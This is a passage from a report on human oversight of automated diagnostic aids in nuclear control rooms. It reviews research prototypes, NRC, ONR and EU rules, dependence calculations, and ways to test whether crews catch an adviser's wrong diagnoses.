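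The experiment also provided a small check on the group's method of predicting human error. The method gave a 0.8% chance of a mistake on one step. The six students made two mistakes on that step, a rate of one in three if each did it once. The comparison is biased against the method, because the researchers chose the step for those mistakes and the students were rushing to win a reward. Still, the gap is a reason not to let such predictions control anything important until someone has tested them on many more people.

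### NuHF-Claw estimates the operator's risk of error

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that limits its own authority according to how likely the operator is to make a mistake. A neural network first diagnoses the event from plant data, and AutoGraph finds the path through the screens for the relevant procedure. Two other components then assess the operator.

The first is a "cognitive twin", a simulated operator. A language model writes code for ACT-R, a program that imitates human memory, attention and movement, and ACT-R estimates how long a person would need for the task. NuHF-Claw assumes that actual times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow performances. If the median time is *m* and the operator has a fixed time *t*, the chance of running out of time is

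*P*ₜ = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / 0.28),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a median of 60 seconds and 90 seconds available, the chance is about 7%. With 120 seconds available, it falls to 0.7%.

The second component uses a language model to estimate the chance of a mistake in thinking, given conditions such as task difficulty. A "safety gate" combines both estimates with the operator's predicted workload and confusion into a single probability. If the probability is low, the software may help the operator navigate the screens. If it is high, the software can only make suggestions and explain the risk, and the operator must approve the suggestions.

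A serious gap in this design is that the gate considers only the operator's chance of making a mistake and does not measure whether the software's own advice is right. If the neural network misdiagnoses the event and the wrong procedure is easy to follow, the estimated risk will be low, and the software could take the operator straight to the wrong screen.

The gate also requires human judgement when the software estimates that the operator is least able to provide it. An overloaded operator may approve a suggestion just to get rid of it. Letting the software act alone in a dangerous moment would be worse, but also sending the suggestion to the supervisor or the shift technical advisor would be a better safeguard.

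The language model is also slow: it can take up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation. At Three Mile Island, the operator decided to cut back the injection pumps about 150 seconds after they started automatically. Xiao and colleagues list faster responses as future work.

The NuHF-Claw paper reports a test of the system on a simulated reactor shutdown. It first says that three graduate students took part, but later refers to six participants. Six fits better with the session lengths, which were 20 to 40 minutes each and about three hours in total. These lengths match the AutoGraph experiment so closely that the data may be the same. The predicted task times agreed closely with the students' recorded times, and the predicted workload agreed with the questionnaire results.

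These results support the simulated operator, but only for students doing a routine task. They don't support the claim that NuHF-Claw preserves human authority, because Xiao and colleagues report no trial in which anyone accepted or rejected one of its recommendations. Human authority is a rule in the design that limits what the software can do without permission, but a person with full formal authority can still approve every recommendation. To measure whether operators use that authority, the researchers would have to give licensed operators some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

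### Predicting whether operators know what is happening

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) worked with one of the researchers behind AutoGraph and NuHF-Claw on a way to predict situation awareness, so that a control-room system could warn when a crew is losing track of the plant. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* uses 212 reports of events at Chinese plants between 2007 and 2021. Five experts rated each event on 11 factors, such as training, stress, task difficulty and the quality of the displays. From these ratings and further expert judgements, Chen and colleagues built a network of probabilities that updates as an operator's stress and attention change.

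They then tested it on 41 people, including 33 licensed operators, by far the strongest sample of the three projects. Teams of two or three handled a simulated steam generator tube rupture for about 25 minutes. Sensors recorded their skin conductance, as a sign of stress, and their pupil size, as a sign of attention. The simulator paused twice for factual questions about the plant, and afterwards the operators rated their own awareness.

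The predictions were close to the measurements, but awareness changed so little that almost any sensible guess would have been close. Between diagnosis and the end of the scenario, measured awareness fell from 0.791 to 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicted awareness fell from 0.776 to 0.762. The average error over the four phases that Chen and colleagues compare was about 2%. It would have been 0.7% if the network had kept its starting value of 0.778 throughout. These figures are also averages, so they don't show whether the network can identify an individual crew that is losing awareness, which a warning system has to do.

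A separate neural network predicted how operators would rate their own awareness, with an average error of 14% in the simplest version. Continuous monitoring depends on tracking changes over time, but a version that did this explained only about a third of the variation in the ratings. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model can replace the questionnaire. Even perfect predictions would have limited value, because self-ratings can't show what operators have missed.

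The model is a particularly poor guide to the effects of automation. When awareness was set to failed in the network, automation was among the factors whose estimated contribution rose least. However, the experts rated automation on a scale from "low automation (error-prone)" to high automation with human oversight, with higher scores treated as more favourable. This scale builds in the assumption that automation helps, a point on which the Halden researchers and their critics disagree. Chen and colleagues also chose the 212 reports because each mentioned a failure of awareness, so they had no events with good awareness for comparison.

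The existing data could support a better test, which is whether the stress and attention readings from the minutes before each of the two pauses identify the teams that had missed something about the plant. The operators' answers during the pauses show which teams those were. If the readings can identify them, a supervisor might be able to use the warning. If not, the system would give crews another display to rely on for reassurance, even when they have missed something.

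## What regulators require, and how oversight can be tested

An American company that wants to build a control room around automated aids, or add an important one to an existing control room, may have to satisfy the NRC that people can still oversee the automation. NRC staff rely mainly on two guides. The *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), last revised in 2012, covers how a company designs and tests the human side of a plant. Its companion, NUREG-0700, covers the resulting displays and controls. Neither is legally binding, because only laws, regulations, licences and orders can impose requirements.

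### Deciding what people should do

Suppose a company proposes advisory software that detects a leaking steam generator tube and identifies the affected generator. The review starts with the functions that keep the plant safe, such as removing heat from the reactor. The company assigns each function to people, to automation or to both, at one of five levels: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception or fully automatic. Automation suits actions that must be done within seconds, repeated often or performed very precisely. People should keep the functions that need judgement, plus some that keep them aware enough to take over or prevent boredom.

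The company also has to count the work that automation creates for people, who must monitor it, notice when it fails and take control. It then has to consider all of their assigned tasks together, because monitoring duties that are reasonable individually may add up to more than a crew can do.

Task analysis identifies what people need to do each job. The NRC wants it to cover using automated aids and recognising that automation has failed. For the leak adviser, the company would have to describe how an operator discovers that the adviser has named the wrong generator. The operator reads the radiation monitor on each steam line, sees that the highest reading is on a different line, and tells the supervisor. The radiation readings therefore belong beside the diagnosis. If the analysis covered only correct advice, its single step would be reading the generator's name, and the designer would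 have no reason to show anything else.

### Checking the displays

The company must next explain what the crew is responsible for when it uses computerised support systems, including when to override automatic equipment. It must also identify how automation failures would affect people and the plant, what operators need to see to detect these failures in time, and which backups they can use. One of the NRC's examples is a degraded sensor that makes operators think something is wrong with the plant.

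Several of the more specific criteria stem from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The control room must show whether relief valves are open or closed, how much emergency feedwater is flowing, and, unambiguously, whether the core has too little cooling. Maintenance tags should not block the operators' view of indications, as one did during the accident. A reviewer can check these points on a drawing or mock-up, but will find it much harder to tell from a drawing whether operators will notice in time that an automated adviser is wrong.

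The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700) contains detailed criteria for features such as alarms, graphs and labels. Its section on automation covers aids for analysing a situation and making decisions. A reviewer may accept a display that departs from a criterion. An appendix to the 2020 edition covered topics, including automation, with questions that matter to human performance but had been researched too little to support detailed criteria. The NRC's staff can handle those questions case by case. The current edition, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), adds a section on making the different parts of a control room work together. This is relevant to advisers because the students at the simulated formaldehyde plant did worse when they thought their adviser and their procedure conflicted.

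### Validation with crews

Integrated system validation is the last test before a design goes into service. Crews work through accidents and ordinary operations on a simulator that closely reproduces the control room, and the company measures whether people, procedures and equipment together keep the plant safe.

The NRC sets a higher standard for these tests than most experiments on automation have met. Participants should represent the plant's staff, for example licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers. The company should not select crews for their skill or include people who took part in earlier evaluations. The people running the validation should not have worked on the design. Participants should practise until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios themselves. The company must state the pass mark for each measure in advance and explain where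 it came from. The company also measures situation awareness and workload, and records errors of omission and commission.

The scenarios should include the monitoring of important automatic systems, sudden jumps in workload, and situations designed to cause human errors so that the company can see whether crews recover. Textbook accidents and ones that crews are expected to handle well should not make up most of the set. One suggested scenario is a steam generator tube rupture in which the radiation monitors have failed. The remaining signs, slight changes in pressure and level, could have other causes, so the crew has to reason from its knowledge of the plant. An automated adviser that depended on those monitors would probably give no advice or wrong advice here.

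The NRC's examples of failed displays and computer-based procedures involve a loss of processing or display, which a crew is likely to notice. A company can cover those examples by blanking the adviser's screen. It should also test what happens when the adviser keeps running and identifies the wrong generator. The NRC's wider criteria on automation failures and deliberately induced errors allow such a test, but a reviewer may have to ask for it.

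A company changing an existing plant may not need this validation if it can reasonably expect the change to have little or no effect on workload and the likelihood of error. A diagnostic adviser should rarely qualify for this exemption, even if it adds only one screen, because it changes how the crew looks for a fault.

### Part 53 and advanced reactors

The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors. Some new designs may have no conventional control room or licensed operators, and one crew may supervise several reactors remotely. In 2026, the NRC finalised Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Morrow and Hughes Green, who work on human factors at the NRC, explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026) that these rules require state-of-the-art human-factors principles wherever people are expected to perform or support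 safety or emergency functions.

Part 53 calls a plant "self-reliant" if it does not need operators to act to limit the harm from an accident. Whether a plant is self-reliant helps determine how much human-factors work the company must do and how deeply the NRC reviews that work.

The accompanying staff guidance, the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (draft, October 2024), replaces a uniform review with a plan for each application. The reviewer first describes how people will run the plant, then identifies the features that could cause trouble, decides which of the company's human-factors activities to examine, chooses the standards to apply, and assembles the plan. The draft also lists requirements that do not depend on these choices, including rules on displaying safety measurements, automatically indicating when a safety system is bypassed, and showing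 directly whether equipment is in the state needed to do its job. The relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island would not have met the last of these requirements.

A lighter review makes sense for a reactor that stays safe without its operators, since a crew that trusts a faulty adviser there can lose electricity production but not the core. The difficult designs are highly automated ones in which people are still expected to step in when something unexpected happens. Morrow and Hughes Green point out that these designs pose different problems from a plant where the operator can do little more than press a shutdown button. A count of required human actions would make these designs look undemanding, although their operators would have the least practice and the hardest diagnoses. Reviewers who scale a review should therefore consider how hard each remaining action is as well as how many there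 are.

### What regulators have decided about AI

In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI. They concluded that success would depend on "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI systems, according to *Nuclear Regulators Call For 'Right Balance Of Trust' With Human Operators* (Kraev, 2024). They did not expect the nuclear industry to agree on standards for AI soon, and recommended adapting existing nuclear standards until then. The principles also cover data quality, the management of AI after installation, and the safety case a company must make. They set out what to consider, but do not define how much trust is right.

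A month later, the NRC published a study of whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute conducted the study, examining the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. Many of the gaps arise because a guide assumes that a person will do something that software could now do.

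The category on training and human factors leaves open whether operators should train only on the controls they still work themselves, and whether an AI system needs a switch for handing control back to an operator. If the plant has such a switch, operators must practise what they will do after using it, including the tasks that the AI normally performs. Otherwise, they would be out of practice when they took over in a difficult situation, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

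The NRC's position had changed little by November 2026. It still cited the study's conclusion that the agency's framework is generally sufficient, though more guidance might help in some areas. The NRC is working with French and German organisations on software that classifies reports of events at plants, with experts making the final judgement. The most visible change is that, under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. *Super Intelligence* (2026), published by the NRC, explains that both terms refer to the same technology.

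### Weld films and waste in the British sandbox

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has examined specific uses in more detail, although not in control rooms. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a sandbox, like RegLab #1, that covered two uses: finding defects in X-ray images of welds, and identifying and measuring radioactive waste. ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with British regulation, but this is not a formal regulatory position.

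In the weld project, AI would inspect every image first. A radiographer would review those in which it found defects serious enough to need action, but only occasionally look at images it had cleared. The target is the industry's existing standard, a 90% chance of detecting such a defect, demonstrated with 95% confidence. At exactly 90%, the AI would miss ten of every 100 such defects. If the radiographer examined a tenth of the cleared images and made no mistakes, they would find about one of those ten. Other layers of protection at the plant would have to deal with the rest.

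One of the waste projects has a more independent check. AI picks out certain items from camera images, and a gamma detector, which does not use AI, checks whether they are radioactive. The two are unlikely to make the same mistake. But the detector checks the items the AI picks out, so it may not reveal items the AI missed. The AI's detection performance was about 80%, while the careful manual process it would replace had put no waste in the wrong category.

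The participants thought operators should understand what an AI system is for, how it fails and when to doubt it. They also wanted companies to consider how relying on AI would affect people's skills in the long term, especially where a person makes the final decision or must take over if the AI is unavailable. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them only as experience shows they are unnecessary. This is sensible if a plant keeps measuring the AI's errors independently. If it counts only the errors supervisors notice, complacent supervision will make the AI look better than it is.

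### Article 14 and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

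Awareness of the bias is a modest goal, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent it. A company could meet the wording of this clause with an on-screen warning and a training module. The broader duty to make oversight effective is more useful, because a company can test whether oversight works by giving people wrong output and counting how many reject it.

Whether the Act treats a nuclear control-room tool as high-risk depends on what the tool does. The Act as adopted does not exempt nuclear plants or mention them by name. Its high-risk list includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. The preamble describes these components as ones that directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

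A machine-learning tool that started emergency cooling would almost certainly qualify as high-risk, while one that searches old maintenance reports probably would not. The leak adviser is a less clear case. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people, and a wrong diagnosis could do that, though a company could argue that the adviser only informs the crew. The better reading seems to be that an adviser is high-risk if the plant relies on it to recognise or respond to an accident. An adviser built entirely on rules that people wrote might not count as AI under the Act, even though its users are just as tempted to follow its advice.

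These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including electricity supply. For AI in products covered by other European safety laws, such as machinery, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, oversight of a control-room adviser in Europe depends mainly on each country's nuclear regulator.

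### When the operator and the aid fail together

None of these rules gives a figure for how much protection a human supervisor provides. A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on whether the supervisor works independently. Suppose an aid errs once in 100 demands, and an operator working independently would miss one of those errors in 10. Both then fail in

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

of demands, or once in 1,000.

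But an operator who has just seen the aid's answer is not working independently. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes, has a standard way of allowing for this. In a 1983 handbook for the NRC, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann gave formulas for the chance that a person fails a task after failure on a related one. If *p* is the chance of failing the second task independently, then under high dependence it becomes

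(1 + *p*)/2.

This is halfway between *p* and certain failure. With *p* = 0.1, it is 0.55, so the operator misses 55% of the aid's errors. The aid and the operator both fail in 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055 of demands, or 5.5 in 1,000. The operator still provides some protection, but much less than the first calculation suggested.

Swain and Guttmann made the formula for linked human tasks, such as one operator checking another's work, but some evidence suggests it is also roughly right for a person working with a program. In Manzey's first experiment, one in 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the critical fault, while 18 of the 42 students with an adviser followed its wrong diagnosis. With *p* = 1/14, high dependence predicts a failure rate of 54%, and the handbook's formula for moderate dependence, (1 + 6*p*)/7, predicts 20%. The actual rate was 43%. One experiment with students can't establish the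 right formula for a control room, but it is a good reason to reject the assumption of independence.

By the same calculation, if training cut the operator's probability of failing when working alone, *p*, from 0.1 to 0.01, the joint failure rate under high dependence would fall only from 5.5 to 5.05 in 1,000. Making the original operator fully independent of the aid would reduce it to 1 in 1,000. This suggests that a plant may gain more by having someone read a separate instrument before seeing the aid's answer than by further training in diagnosis, if doing so keeps that person's judgement independent.

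### The Ohio State experiment

A plant needs to know how often crews accept the aid's errors. The best model for measuring this is a nursing study, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), which tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State University. Each person looked at ten patients' records and rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that each patient would soon need emergency care.

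People worked with no AI help, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI markings on the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the markings. They could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers also varied the AI's advice from accurate to badly wrong, and argued that anyone evaluating such a tool should test people with good, mediocre and poor advice.

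Accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60%, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100%. This is possible if the score measures how well people distinguish emergencies from other cases. For example, someone who rates their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients has a margin of 3 points. If misleading advice changes those ratings to 4 and 5, the margin falls to −1 because they are now more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

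The markings on the data made little difference when the screen also showed a prediction. People followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the marked data did not support it. This is another reason not to rely on explanations to expose a wrong diagnosis. It also suggests that designers could try making the leading diagnosis less prominent than the readings that support or contradict it.

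The experiment was large enough to be convincing about how individuals respond, at least among student nurses. It included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether professionals do better. Each participant judged only ten cases, so the percentages could change with a different set of patients. Nobody used the AI for months or worked in a crew with assigned roles. Because of these limits, the percentages do not apply to reactor operators, though the same method can be used to test them.

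### The same test for a control-room crew

A company validating the leak adviser could vary its output in the same way. In the table, generator A is leaking in every scenario.

| What the adviser does | What the crew should achieve |
|---|---|
| It is switched off | Find the leak from the instruments, which gives a baseline |
| It correctly names A | Isolate A sooner than the baseline |
| It reports a leak in either A or B | Do at least as well as the baseline |
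| It names B | Isolate A before a time limit set in advance |
| It shows no message because an input has frozen | Notice the leak within the time the plant allows |

The two scenarios in which the adviser is wrong or silent should have separate pass marks. If the company averages all five scenarios, fast responses to correct advice could hide a failure to catch bad advice. To judge an adviser's overall value fairly, the company should compare it with the existing control room. The NRC already accepts an existing system as one basis for a pass mark.

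The NRC advises companies to balance the order of the scenarios across crews, but some crews would then meet the wrong diagnosis first, before they had any reason to trust the adviser. It would be better to balance the other scenarios and keep the wrong diagnosis for later. It need not come much later, because the students in Manzey's study followed a wrong diagnosis about as readily after five correct ones as after 20.

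The main obstacle to testing oversight is the number of crews required. If each crew accepts a wrong diagnosis with probability *a*, the chance that *n* crews all reject it is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. If *a* were 31%, eight crews would still all reject it about 5% of the time, so a company that got this result could not confidently claim that fewer than three crews in ten would be misled. To show with 95% confidence that crews catch at least 90% of wrong diagnoses, the company would need 29 crews that all reject the wrong diagnosis, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If one crew accepted it, the company would need 46 crews in total.

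The British weld project sets this standard for its AI, and here it is applied to the people supervising one. It also fits the example of an aid that errs once in 100 demands. If crews miss at most one in 10 of its errors, the joint failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Proving that figure directly would require about 3,000 demands without a joint failure, more than any simulator programme could supply. Testing crews with planted errors avoids this, but only works if those errors are as hard to spot as real ones, since even an inattentive crew would notice an obviously absurd diagnosis.

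### Training with deliberate failures

Retraining sessions could provide the missing crews if instructors occasionally made the adviser give wrong advice without telling the crews. Five plants with the same adviser and six crews each would supply 30 crews in one round of training, as long as the first crews did not warn the others.

The exercise might also improve oversight. If an adviser makes one error in 100 consultations, a crew that consults it 20 times a year will see a real error about once in five years, so most of what operators learn about its mistakes would have to come from the simulator. Seeing one early failure helped Manzey's students, but nobody appears to have tested this on licensed crews with a modern adviser.

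If instructors stage failures in too many exercises, say half, crews may learn to ignore the adviser in the plant, where it is right 99% of the time. Instructors should tell crews the adviser's actual error rate and score how they respond to correct advice, because otherwise a crew that rejects everything would get full marks. They should also vary the type of failure, because operators who have only seen the adviser name the wrong generator may learn to check names but not question why it has shown no message all night.

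At little extra cost, a plant could measure how long the effect of this training lasts. Some crews would face their first planted failure three months before a common test, others a year before, and a third group only during the test. If the crews trained a year earlier accept the wrong diagnosis as often as the crews without this training, annual exercises are too rare.
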